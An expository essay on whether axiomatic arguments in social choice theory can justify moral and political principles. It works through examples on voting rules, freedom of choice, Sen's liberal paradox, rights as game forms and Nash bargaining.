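# Can Axioms Justify Moral and Political Principles?

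## What an axiomatic argument is and what is disputed about it

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how individual preferences, judgements or welfare levels combine into a collective decision or ranking. Economists do most of the work in it, alongside some philosophers, political scientists and computer scientists. Their main tool is the axiomatic method, in which they state a moral or political ideal, such as the equal treatment of voters, as a precise condition called an axiom, and then prove which procedures satisfy it. They have applied the method to elections, the division of a bankrupt firm's assets, the assignment of pupils to schools and, more recently, the human judgements that companies use to train AI systems. People who use the method disagree about what its proofs achieve. Some think a proof can give us a reason to accept a moral principle, while others think it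 only shows what follows from ideals that need some other defence.

### A vote with two winners

Suppose five people have to choose among three options. Three rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A.

The five voters could compare the options in pairs. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so A is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. Or they could use the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the points are added up over all voters.

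| Option | Points from the three voters | Points from the two voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

So B wins the Borda count. If C withdraws, three voters still prefer A to B and two still prefer B to A. With only two options, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, so A now wins by three to two. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and C was never a serious contender, since all five voters ranked it below B.

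The Borda count violates Condorcet consistency, the condition that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, it should be the only winner. This seems to count against the Borda count, but the method satisfies reinforcement, a condition that is about as hard to object to. Reinforcement requires that if two groups vote separately and some options win in both, exactly those options should win when the groups pool their ballots.

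The two conditions conflict when six voters join the original five. Two of them rank A over C over B, two rank C over B over A, and two rank B over A over C. Each option stands first, second and third equally often on the newcomers' ballots, so any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must produce a three-way tie among them. By reinforcement, whichever option won among the original five should then win among all eleven. The Borda count satisfies reinforcement here, because the newcomers give each option six points and B still leads A by 13 to 12. In head-to-head votes, however, six of the eleven voters prefer B to A and seven prefer B to C, so B is now the Condorcet winner, whereas A was the Condorcet winner among the original five. Every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner must therefore switch from A to B, which violates reinforcement.

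The arithmetic does not determine which of the two conditions to give up. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (2025) notes that voting specialists have reached no consensus on the best procedure and have historically not been unanimous about the axioms either.

### Rules, axioms and theorems

An aggregation rule is a function that takes individuals' preferences or utilities and returns a collective choice or ranking. It must give an answer for every possible combination of ballots, each of which theorists call a profile. With three options there are six possible rankings, so five voters can produce 7,776 profiles. If ties are possible, each profile has seven possible outcomes, and a formula in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the number of conceivable rules as 7 to the power 7,776, a figure with more than 6,500 digits. Nobody can inspect that many rules one by one,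 so theorists use axioms to narrow the set.

A familiar example is the Pareto principle, which requires the collective ranking to place one option above another if everyone prefers it. For rules that pick winners without ranking the rest, it requires that an option not win if all voters prefer the same alternative to it. In the five-voter example, the principle excludes C but does not decide between A and B, because the voters disagree about them.

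Theorems come from combining axioms, as a small election shows. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, count the possible voting rules for two voters choosing between two options. There are four combinations of ballots and three outcomes (one option wins, the other wins, or they tie), which makes 81 rules. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same when the voters exchange ballots, and 27 rules satisfy it. Neutrality requires that if the two options trade places on every ballot, they also trade places in the result, and nine rules satisfy it. Only three rules satisfy both axioms, because together they force a tie whenever the voters disagree. When the voters agree, the option they both prefer could win, the option they both reject could win, or there could be a tie.

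Adding the Pareto principle removes the last two possibilities and leaves a single rule, under which agreement decides and disagreement produces a tie. This is a small example of a characterization theorem, which proves that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a given list of axioms. Adding a ban on ties instead leaves no rule. An impossibility theorem proves that no rule satisfies all the axioms on a list. The eleven-voter example contains another such theorem, that no rule that treats voters alike and options alike satisfies both Condorcet consistency and reinforcement. The most famous impossibility theorem, which the American economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns collective rankings of three or more options.

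### "Obviously true" and "obviously desirable"

Endriss and Schmidtlein point out that a mathematical logician uses "axiom" for something "obviously true", while a social choice theorist uses it for something "obviously desirable". The word "obviously" is too strong in the second case. They themselves say that nobody need accept the standard axioms in all circumstances, and Condorcet consistency and reinforcement cannot both be beyond dispute if accepting one means giving up the other. A safer definition, close to theirs, is that an axiom is a precisely stated property that someone argues a rule or ranking ought to have.

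The argument for an axiom matters as much as its precision. "The winner is always the option whose name comes first in the alphabet" is as exact a property as anonymity, and a mathematician could prove theorems about it, but it is not an axiom of social choice theory because nobody has given a reason to want it. Endriss and Schmidtlein say that such reasons have to come from outside the formal system, usually from philosophy and sometimes from common sense, and that mathematical argument can begin only once someone has settled on a list of axioms. They say this of both logic and social choice.

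They also distinguish two ways to fix what an axiom means. One is to state the idea behind it, and the other is to list all the rules that satisfy it. Axioms based on different ideas can be satisfied by the same rules. With two voters and two options, a majority has to consist of both voters, so exactly the same rules satisfy the Pareto principle and Condorcet consistency. Their rationales still differ, since the Pareto principle rests on the authority of unanimous agreement and Condorcet consistency on the authority of a majority. Someone could accept the Pareto principle in the two-voter case without being committed to following a majority of three against two.

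Mongin (2003), in *L'axiomatisation et les théories économiques*, was more sceptical. As Endriss and Schmidtlein report his argument, the distinction between axioms and the rule they characterize is formally arbitrary, because both are conditions on the same function. A characterization is interesting because people can attach moral ideas to the axioms that they would not have seen by looking at the rule. For example, few people find the Borda count compelling from its scoring formula alone, but it is easier to have an opinion about reinforcement, one of the axioms that characterize it.

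### The steps of an axiomatic argument

An argument from axioms to a moral or political conclusion has six steps, but published papers often state only the middle ones. The conflict between Condorcet consistency and reinforcement can illustrate the steps.

1. Ideal. Someone holds, in ordinary words, that the majority should get its way, and also that two groups which agree on a winner should not lose that winner by voting together.
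2. Axiom. A theorist turns each ideal into an exact condition. "The majority should get its way" becomes Condorcet consistency, although it could have become something else, for instance the condition that an option wins whenever more than half the voters rank it first.
3. Framework. The theorist decides what goes into a rule and what comes out. In the example voters submit rankings, which contain no information about how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. The number of voters can also change. Endriss and Schmidtlein work with a fixed set of voters, and in their framework nobody could even state reinforcement.
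4. Proof. The six extra ballots show that no rule treating voters alike and options alike can satisfy both conditions.
5. Interpretation. Someone translates the result back into ordinary words, perhaps as "majority rule conflicts with consistency between districts". A defender of majority rule can contest the translation here. The six newcomers tie overall, but four of them prefer B to A, so it is not clear that adding them should leave the contest between A and B untouched.
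6. Verdict. Someone decides what to do about it: abandon one of the ideals, restrict it to certain cases, or reject the framework.

Mathematics can settle only the proof, so an argument with a flawless proof can still go wrong at any of the other five steps. Endriss and Schmidtlein, though interested in axioms as formal objects, insist that any meaningful axiomatic analysis must start and end with the normative content of the principles.

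### Three views of what the proof contributes

Researchers do speak of justification. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) describes research that uses axioms to "evaluate, explain or justify decisions", and *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) presents normative theory as beginning with the idea that committing to a voting rule means committing to the axioms that define it. There are at least three ways to understand this talk of justification.

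On the grounding view, an axiomatic derivation can itself give us a reason to accept an ethical principle. For example, someone who finds each axiom in a set compelling, and then learns that only one rule satisfies them all, gains a reason to adopt that rule.

On the clarifying view, axioms only clarify the structure and consequences of ideals that people must defend by other arguments. Someone who follows an axiomatic argument learns what the axioms commit them to, but whether to accept the axioms remains as open as before.

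On the coherence view, theorems contribute to justification by linking principles to judgements about cases, so that support for either, or doubt about it, extends to the other. The model is reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. List and Valentini's *The Methodology of Political Theory* includes this among the methods for assessing political theories.

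### From Hilbert to Thomson's guide

Schlimm (2013), in *Axioms in mathematical practice*, describes an orthodox picture, dating back to Aristotle, in which axiomatization comes last and puts an already developed field in order. Those who accept this picture often also hold that axioms are immediate truths. Non-Euclidean geometry undermined this picture in the nineteenth century, since mathematicians could deny one of Euclid's postulates and still obtain a workable geometry. The German mathematician David Hilbert then made axioms a research tool. He asked which axioms a given piece of mathematics needed, and whether they were consistent with and independent of one another, rather than whether they were self-evident.

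Economists adopted this in the first half of the twentieth century. Ragnar Frisch axiomatized the theory of individual choice in 1926 to measure utility from statistical data. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of a numerical utility. Neither project was about morality. In 1950 Jacob Marschak went further and presented such axioms as norms that extend logic and arithmetic to decisions, though still only to a single person's choices.

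Arrow applied the method to collective decisions, and his conditions were openly ethical requirements that a society could reasonably place on its procedures. In 1970 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen extended the approach to conflicts between personal liberty and the Pareto principle. Writers also began to ask how much such results should change our views. Charles Plott, in a 1976 survey cited by Endriss and Schmidtlein, wrote that when a theorem proves our postulates inconsistent, "our philosophical positions must be altered accordingly". Mongin ended his 2003 essay by objecting to the notion of axiomatization that normative economics had adopted.

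Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*, set out the components of an axiomatic study, common mistakes in formulating axioms, and the need to check that the axioms in a characterization are independent. Axioms are logically independent if none follows from the others, and conceptually independent if no two express the same idea in different words. As Endriss and Schmidtlein recall, Thomson also warned against starting from a favourite rule and looking for a neat set of axioms that only it satisfies. A study should start from the properties that matter. This matters for justification because axioms chosen to reach a rule are weak evidence that the rule deserves support.

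In an interview with Chun and Chambers (2021), published as *William Thomson*, Thomson described axioms as "the reasons, written in mathematical form" for an interest in particular rules. The goal of the axiomatic program, he said, is to find which lists of properties can hold together and which cannot. His test for an axiom is whether the man on the street would understand the idea behind it and, at least in some circumstances, endorse it. He admitted that researchers sometimes need a less compelling axiom to make progress on a hard model. In his opinion, the economist's job is to work out what value judgements imply, which he considers value-free science. The economist can leave the judgements themselves to the policy maker, the bankruptcy judge or the citizens.

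### Formal work and political philosophy

If the judgements belong to someone else, political philosophers are an obvious audience for the theorems. In *Formal models in normative political theory*, Chung and Kogelmann (2024) argue that formal models are useful to them in three ways. Models can make thought experiments more rigorous. They can show that a set of normative principles is consistent, which for axioms means giving at least one rule that satisfies all of them, such as the agreement-or-tie rule in the two-voter election. They can also give some insight into how a new kind of institution would work before there are data about it. These benefits are modest, since a proof of consistency removes only one objection to a set of principles, and many bad principles are consistent. Chung and Kogelmann also acknowledge that the field would need criteria for telling good models from poor ones,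 and that its research focus might shift.

Philosophers have adopted the axiomatic method only in part, and mainstream political theory uses very little mathematics. List and Valentini think political theory and social choice theory differ mainly in method, since both study how to distribute benefits and burdens. They note that Arrow, Sen and the economist John Harsanyi influenced John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, the book that did most to shape political theory after 1971, and that later formal work on justice and population drew on philosophers in turn.

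In the abstract of his conference paper *Applying Axiomatic-Deductive Methods*, the political scientist Keith Dowding gives two main reasons for this. The first is that the results are technical, so people without the training ignore them. The second is that it is often unclear what a result demonstrates, and hard to apply it to existing philosophical debates. He allows for exceptions, including Sen, Brian Barry and Robert Nozick. More accessible writing would help with the technical difficulty, but it would help less with the second problem, because even some people who use the method are unsure what its results demonstrate.

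In *Social Choice and the Grammar of Rights and Freedoms*, Dowding (2004) faults formal writers as well as philosophers. He complains that formal writers often begin from simplistic intuitive accounts of a concept and neglect what analytic political theorists have already worked out about it. He thinks formal work on rights and freedoms goes wrong from the start for this reason. On his view, the error occurs when writers turn an ideal into an axiom, before they have proved anything.

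## Turning an ideal into an axiom

Dowding notes that theorists have applied axiomatic methods to concepts such as freedom and rights. In both cases, they started from conditions that looked modest and derived a conclusion few people wanted to accept. Critics then had to work out whether the fault lay in the ideal or in the condition meant to express it.

### Freedom as a menu

A claim about freedom normally involves a person, an obstacle and something the person might do. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, take this analysis from the philosopher Gerald MacCallum and use it to explain Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive freedom. A woman has the negative freedom to travel abroad if nobody prevents her from going. She has the positive freedom only if no obstacle of any kind prevents her, so she lacks it if she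 cannot pay for the ticket.

Welfare economists have mostly studied positive freedom, which they represent as a menu, the set of outcomes a person can choose from. In *Freedom*, a set of lecture slides on ranking such menus, Ryan (2012) takes the overall stock of options as given and acknowledges that this ignores negative freedoms. For example, someone whose government forbids travel and someone who cannot afford it both have a menu with one option, staying at home. No ranking of menus can distinguish the two, so negative freedom is left out before anyone proposes an axiom.

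### Three axioms that lead to counting

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposes three axioms for comparing the freedom that menus of options offer.

- Single options: all menus with one option offer equal freedom, since none of them leaves anything to choose.
- Two options: a menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
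- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus leaves their ranking unchanged.

The ranking must also be transitive, so if menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B, and B at least as much as menu C, then A offers at least as much as C. It follows that one menu offers more freedom than another exactly when it contains more options.

The proof begins with menus of equal size. Any two menus with one option each tie, by the single-options axiom. If all menus of some size *n* tie, then any two menus of size *n* + 1 that share an option also tie. Removing the shared option from both leaves two menus of size *n*, which tie, and by independence they still tie when that option is added back.

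If the two menus have nothing in common, we can build a third by replacing one option in the first menu with an option from the second. For {train, bus} and {car, bicycle}, the third menu could be {train, car}. It shares an option with each original menu, so it ties with both, and by transitivity the original menus tie with each other. The same reasoning takes us from menus of one option to menus of two, then three, and so on.

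The axioms also rank menus of different sizes. By the two-options axiom, {train, bus} offers more freedom than {train}. If we add a car to both, independence implies that {train, bus, car} offers more freedom than {train, car}. Adding a bicycle to both then shows that a menu of four options offers more than a menu of three, and so on. Since all menus of the same size offer equal freedom, any larger menu offers more freedom than any smaller one.

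Suppose one commuter can take either a train or a blue car, while another can take either that blue car or a second one that is almost identical. Both menus have two options, so the theorem implies that the commuters have equal freedom, even though the second has to drive either way. We can reach the same conclusion without the full theorem, because the train alone and the second blue car alone offer equal freedom, and independence preserves the tie when we add the first blue car to both.

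Pattanaik and Xu called their axioms "plausible" but the counting principle "naive", and did not present the theorem as showing that freedom is a matter of counting. The blue car example suggests that the problem is the independence axiom. Adding a blue car when the only option is the train gives the commuter a new way to travel, but adding it when the only option is another blue car gives them almost nothing. Independence excludes this difference because it does not let an option's contribution depend on what is already on the menu.

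### Objections to counting, and some repairs

Sen objected instead that the value of the options matters. If we measure freedom by counting options, a choice among three jobs that nobody would want gives as much freedom as a choice among three that most people would be glad to have. His objection also challenges the single-options axiom, which implies that someone confined to a job they hate is exactly as free as someone confined to a job they love. Pattanaik and Xu report that Sen and others have therefore given preferences a crucial role in their own rankings of freedom.

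Theorists have repaired the counting rule in several ways, one of which is to count kinds of option. They can restrict independence to new options that are unlike anything on either menu, and require a second option to increase freedom only if it differs enough from the first. The train and the blue car then count as two options, and the two blue cars count as one. But someone has to decide which options are alike, and options cannot always be sorted into groups by similarity. A purple car may be similar to both a blue car and a red one, even though the blue and red cars are not similar to each other.

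Another repair is to count only the options that a reasonable person might choose. This deals with the unwanted jobs, but a plain count of such options can fall when a better one is added. Suppose a commuter can take a slow bus or a slow tram, and reasonable people differ about which is better, so the count is two. The city then opens a fast train that every reasonable person prefers to both. No reasonable person would now choose the bus or the tram, so the count falls to one, although the commuter has lost nothing.

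Another approach ranks menus by both their best option and their size, for example by comparing the best options first and using size only to break ties. This is a sensible way to decide which menu would leave a person better off. It is less clearly a ranking of freedom, because a menu with a single excellent option can then outrank a menu with any number of good ones.

All these repairs assume that a person picks an outcome from a menu. In their later review, Pattanaik and Xu argue that this assumption often fails. A badly paid worker is free to join a strike, but whether it ends in a pay rise or dismissal may depend on how many colleagues join. Listing the worker's possible actions instead of outcomes would not solve the problem, because having many actions is worth little if they all lead to the same result.

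Listing the results each action might have is not enough either. Suppose you and another person each have three actions to choose from, and the possible outcomes are x, y and z.

| Your action | Outcome if the other takes their first action | Outcome if they take their second | Outcome if they take their third |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | y | z |
| b | y | z | x |
| c | z | x | y |

Each of your actions could lead to any of the three outcomes. The same would be true if the rows for b and c were copies of the row for a, but then the other person's action alone would determine the outcome. Pattanaik and Xu think you have more influence in the situation shown in the table, and conclude that the literature has no convincing way to measure such influence.

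The 1990 theorem therefore does not damage the ideal of freedom. People who value freedom of choice can reject the conclusion about the blue cars by giving up the general form of independence, which few of them would have considered part of the ideal. They could have found the mistake without the theorem, by thinking of the train and the two cars when they first read the axiom. But independence looks harmless on its own, and people are more likely to look for a counterexample after learning that it leads to counting. The theorem also shows that anyone who rejects counting must give up at least one of the three axioms or transitivity.

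### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

It is harder to say where the fault lies in the case of rights. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) took the common complaint that majority decision is illiberal, because a majority can overrule people on matters that are their own business, and turned it into a condition on collective choice. His condition L, for liberalism, requires each person to be decisive over at least one pair of social states. This means that whenever the person prefers one state in the pair, society must not choose the other while the preferred one is available. The two states are meant to differ only in some private matter, such as whether that person reads a certain book.

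Sen proved that no rule can satisfy this condition together with the Pareto principle if it has to work for all possible preferences. In his example, there is one copy of a book, a prude who disapproves of it and a lewd reader who enjoys it. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd reader read it. The lewd reader would most like the prude to read it, and would least like it to go unread.

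| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |
| Lewd reader | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether the prude reads the book is his own business, and he would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so society should rank "nobody" above "the prude". Whether the lewd reader reads it is likewise his own business, and he would rather read it than have nobody read it, so society should rank "the lewd reader" above "nobody". But both of them prefer "the prude" to "the lewd reader", so by the Pareto principle society should too. These rankings form a cycle, so whichever option society chooses, the conditions rank another above it.

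Two economists, Hillinger and Lapham, soon objected that Sen had misdescribed liberalism. In a 1971 reply under the same title, Sen observed that they had not questioned the theorem's validity, and he granted that its practical importance depends on exactly how liberalism is interpreted. But he thought their alternative was much worse. On their account, liberalism makes no general presumption in favour of a person's choice once that choice affects other people's welfare. Sen replied that such a liberalism would defend people's freedom to act only as long as nobody objected, so it would add nothing to the Pareto principle and would not address privacy or the rights of minorities. His reply is convincing, because a right that lapses whenever someone objects gives little protection. But it does not show that condition L is the correct account of liberalism.

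### Rights as limits on action

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick made a more radical objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that rights come first and limit what people may do to one another, and that society can rank only the options that remain. In his view, a right therefore doesn't give its holder a say over how society ranks outcomes. If the prude decides not to read the book, then "the prude reads it" is no longer an option for society to rank.

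This fits Nozick's wider theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes rights in his theory as moral claims that precede political institutions and any social contract, and that constrain both. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022), an introduction from a Canadian free-market think tank, retells his case of a mob that will violate many people's rights unless someone violates the rights of one innocent person. Nozick holds that preventing the many violations does not justify committing the one, because rights are not quantities to trade off against each other.

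The economist Kotaro Suzumura traces later game-theoretic accounts of rights back to Nozick's remarks. One of them, *Individual Rights Revisited* (Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1992), argues that Sen's condition often conflicts with our intuitive view of rights. In its counterexample, two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben, each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each has the right to choose which to wear. Ann prefers their shirts to match, while Ben prefers them to differ.

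| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Both white | Both blue | Ann white, Ben blue | Ann blue, Ben white |
| Ben | Ann white, Ben blue | Ann blue, Ben white | Both white | Both blue |

Ann and Ben dress at the same time, and neither knows anything about the other's preferences. Each plays safe by choosing the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad. Ann's worst possible result is her third choice if she wears white and her fourth if she wears blue, so she wears white. Ben reasons likewise and also wears white. But he would have preferred the state in which Ann wears white and he wears blue, which differs from the actual state only in the colour of his shirt. If he is decisive over that pair, as Sen's condition allows, then society has chosen a state that it must not choose. Yet Ben dressed as he pleased, and it would be strange to say that anyone had violated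 his right.

Pattanaik and Xu trace the problem to a requirement implicit in the word "decisive". If Ann owned only a white shirt, and Ben knew it, the two states would be the only possible outcomes, and Ben would get the one he prefers by putting on the blue shirt. Sen's condition requires that state to rank above the other even when more outcomes are possible. Such consistency makes sense for a planner who chooses among complete social states, but nobody chooses the combination of Ann's shirt and Ben's, and a right to choose one's own clothes does not guarantee anything about the combination.

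They also doubt that any aggregation rule can represent such rights. If Ann and Ben become optimists and each chooses the shirt with the best possible result, Ann wears white and Ben wears blue. Their preferences and the possible outcomes are the same as before, but the result is different. A rule that turns preferences into social choices has to select the same result in both cases.

Gaertner and colleagues instead represent a right as part of a game form, which lists the actions each person may take and the outcome of each combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. Ann and Ben may each wear either shirt, nobody may stop them, and whatever they wear is compatible with their rights. This is much closer to how people ordinarily talk about rights.

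### What game forms leave out

Pattanaik helped develop the game-form account, but in the 2006 review he and Xu argue that it also leaves out people's reasons for acting. The right to practise a religion forbids an employer to dismiss a worker because of the worker's religion, but it does not forbid dismissal in general. A list of physical actions cannot capture this distinction because it does not include reasons. One remedy is to look at the employer's whole plan. An employer might plan to dismiss a worker whether the worker is Hindu or Muslim, to keep the worker in either case, or to dismiss the worker only if they belong to one particular religion. The rule can prohibit plans of the last kind. But as Pattanaik and Xu note, we prohibit those plans because they reveal a motive, so the remedy still relies on motives.

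Their other example is a society that has just given women the right to leave home unescorted. A husband will punish his wife if she goes out alone, though he has no right to, and she stays at home. In one version she would have stayed at home anyway. In the other she would have gone out if she had not feared the punishment. Both versions involve the same actions and the same plans, but Pattanaik and Xu think that the husband actually violates her right only in the second. If they are correct, we can use the game form to describe her right, but we need to know her preferences to tell whether he has violated it.

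Not everyone would agree with them about the first version. On the republican account of freedom associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not that power is used. The wife who wants to stay at home would then be unfree too. But adopting this ideal would not avoid Sen's theorem. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* formalizes republican freedom, finds it very similar to Sen's condition, and derives a version of the same conflict with the Pareto principle.

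Sen replied to the game-form theorists in 1992 that a game form specifies which actions are permissible but does not explain why. To decide whether a passenger may smoke in a shared railway carriage, for example, we will want to know how the smoke affects the other passengers and how much they mind. Outcomes and preferences would therefore matter when we choose the game form, even though they are absent from its definition. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that game forms do not need them at all, but it does not defend condition L against the example of the shirts.

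### Changing one assumption at a time

Anyone who invents an example risks building the conclusion into the set-up. Ingham and Wiens, in *Making fair comparisons in political theory*, describe three ways this happens when theorists compare institutions. A comparison is obscure if the theorist leaves one of the alternatives vague. It is mismatched if the theorist puts the alternatives in different circumstances and then credits the institutions with the difference. It is irrelevant if the circumstances are the same for both but unsuited to the theorist's purpose.

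Ingham and Wiens illustrate this with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued for socialism by comparing a camping trip on which everyone shares with one on which everyone bargains. Jason Brennan had objected that Cohen was comparing generous socialists with selfish capitalists, so Ingham and Wiens put the same two campers on both trips. One catches 3 pounds of fish a day and the other gathers 10 pounds of firewood. Each cares about their own consumption, and neither will use force or fraud. If they pool everything, each gets 1.5 pounds of fish and 5 pounds of wood. If they trade at the market price, each still gets 5 pounds of wood, but the one who fishes keeps 2.25 pounds of fish and the other gets 0.75. Someone who still prefers the sharing trip cannot be preferring it because its campers are nicer. Ingham and Wiens admit that their version ignores the effort of fishing and gathering,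 and they suggest adding it next to see whether the judgement survives.

They do not discuss axioms, but their questions are useful for both ideals here. The comparison between the train and the blue cars is fair, because both menus have two options and only their variety differs. Sen's objection to counting is harder to test. A menu of good jobs would leave people better off than a menu of bad ones, so someone who prefers it may be thinking of welfare rather than freedom. The objection works only for people who still think the good menu offers more freedom after setting welfare aside.

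The shirt example assumes that Ann and Ben know nothing of each other's preferences, but a problem arises even if they know everything. Ben would prefer to change his shirt if the two matched, and Ann would prefer to change hers if they did not. So if each is decisive over every pair of states that differ only in that person's shirt, their rights rule out all four outcomes, even without the Pareto principle. This condition is stronger than Sen's, but Pattanaik and Xu consider it true to his idea. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published a conflict of this kind in 1974.

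Sen's own example is also suspicious, because there is only one copy of the book. Pattanaik and Xu point out that someone has to allocate it, so the case is not really one of two people minding their own business. We can avoid this by giving each of them a copy. Suppose that each cares more about what the other reads than about what they read themselves.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
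| Prude | Neither reads | Only the prude reads | Only the lewd reader reads | Both read |
| Lewd reader | Both read | Only the prude reads | Only the lewd reader reads | Neither reads |

The prude prefers not to read the book and the lewd reader prefers to read it, whatever the other does. If they are free to choose, only the lewd reader reads it, yet both would have preferred that only the prude read it. This conflict does not depend on condition L, because it also arises on the game-form account, where all that matters is that each of them may read or not read their own copy.

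One could still question the preferences. Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), in *Individual Rights and Social Evaluations*, consider people who care about how a decision is made as well as its outcome. The lewd reader might want the prude to read the book, but not if someone has to order him to. There would then be no unanimous preference for overriding their choices. But this avoids the conflict only when people have such preferences, and Sen's theorem concerns rules that must work for all possible preferences.

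Condition L misstates the right to decide one's private affairs, as the shirts show. Critics constructed that example in response to Sen's theorem, but they could have done so without it. The theorem also exposed a tension between liberty and the Pareto principle, which remains when we replace the condition with a better account of rights. This tension would have been hard to notice informally, because respecting people's choices and giving everyone what they prefer sound like the same policy. But the theorem does not refute the ideal of liberty, since a liberal can keep it by denying that unanimous preferences should always prevail.

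## Assumptions built into the formal framework

Sen stated condition L openly, so critics could argue with it. Other moral commitments never appear in a list of axioms, because theorists make them earlier, when they decide what information a rule can use. For example, theorists left out negative freedom when they chose to represent freedom by menus.

Sen (1977) observed in *On Weights and Measures* that many principles make certain types of information "inadmissible", meaning that a judgement must stay the same when only that information changes. The admissible information is the informational basis of the judgement. If two situations have the same description in a model, every rule in that model must treat them the same, and axioms can only select from those rules.

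Sen's example in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* is majority voting, where the result depends on people's votes but not directly on their wealth or poverty, or on the intensity of their preferences. Arrow's framework, which admits only preference orderings, has similar limits. Utilitarianism uses more information, but Sen identified three things it excludes, which the encyclopedia entry *Sen, Amartya K. (1933–)* summarizes. Utilitarians judge acts only by the states of affairs they lead to, which excludes motives. They judge those states only by people's utility, which excludes violations of rights. And they add the utilities up, which excludes any special concern for whoever is worst off.

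Welfarism is the assumption that only individuals' utility or welfare levels matter in evaluating outcomes. According to Mongin (2006), in *A Concept of Progress for Normative Economics*, most social choice theory was welfarist until the mid-1980s, and public economics still was when he wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes how theorists have split welfarism into two conditions. Under the first, two outcomes are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them, even if one involves a broken promise. Under the second, the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utility levels in those outcomes, regardless of whether one of the people has a disability. Both conditions are open to dispute, but a theorist who describes outcomes only by their utilities never has to state them.

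### Dividing 100 pounds

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain from an agreement, but only if both consent to it. He described each possible agreement by its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to each person, which is measured on a scale derived from that person's preferences over gambles. He then plotted the pairs of utilities on a graph, which he treated as "a complete representation of the essential features of the situation". From then on, what the two people were dividing, who had produced it and who needed it could matter only through their utilities.

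Economists usually present his theory as four axioms.

- Efficiency: the bargainers do not settle on an agreement if another would give both of them more utility.
- Symmetry: if the graph looks the same when the two people trade places, they receive equal utility.
- Scale invariance: the agreement does not depend on the zero point or the unit of either person's utility scale.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement remains available, the bargainers still choose it. (Arrow used the same name for a different condition.)

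Nash listed only three of these as assumptions about the bargain. Scale invariance came from his theory of utility, in which the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary. He proved that the only possible solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two people's gains in utility, each measured from what that person would have without an agreement.

Suppose Clara and Dan can share 100 pounds if they agree on a division, and get nothing otherwise. Clara's utility equals the number of pounds she receives, and Dan's is the square root of the number he receives. If Clara receives *x* pounds, the product of their utilities is *x* times the square root of 100 − *x*. It is largest when *x* = 2(100 − *x*), so Clara gets 66.67 pounds and Dan gets 33.33.

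The proof compares this problem with a larger one. We can rescale both utilities so that Nash's division gives Clara and Dan 1 each. No other division then gives them a total of more than 2. An equal split, for example, gives Clara 0.75 and Dan 1.22. In the larger problem, every pair of utilities adding up to 2 or less is available. That problem is symmetric, so by efficiency and symmetry its solution is 1 each. Clara and Dan's options all belong to this larger set and include 1 each, so by independence that must be their solution too.

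But the larger problem need not involve Clara and Dan's 100 pounds. It could concern two people sharing 2 pounds, each with utility equal to the money they receive. Nobody produced Clara and Dan's problem by removing options from that one. The proof can apply the larger problem's answer to Clara and Dan only because Nash had already assumed that utilities are all that matters.

### Why Dan gets less

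*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity and reaches a different solution from Nash's. Monotonicity requires that when the options expand in one person's favour, that person does not end up worse off.

Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose that in another negotiation Clara and Dan can have 75 units of utility each, or one can have 100 and the other nothing, or they can hold a lottery over these options. Nash's solution gives them 75 each. Now add an option that gives Clara 100 and Dan 70. Dan's prospects improve in the sense that, for any level of utility Clara might have, he can now have at least as much as before. But the new option has the largest product of utilities, so Nash's solution selects it and Dan drops from 75 to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution instead uses a lottery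 to raise both to about 77.

Their solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained. When Clara and Dan divide the 100 pounds this way, Clara gets £61.80.

| Division | Clara's money | Dan's money | Clara's utility, as a share of her maximum | Dan's utility, as a share of his maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | £50.00 | £50.00 | 50.0% | 70.7% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | £61.80 | £38.20 | 61.8% | 61.8% |
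| Nash | £66.67 | £33.33 | 66.7% | 57.7% |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates Nash's independence axiom. Suppose Clara and Dan agree beforehand that she will not take more than 80 pounds. Neither solution gave her that much, and Nash's does not change. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now measures her gain against a smaller maximum, so her share falls to 54.16 pounds. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the most Clara could have hoped for is relevant to what she should get.

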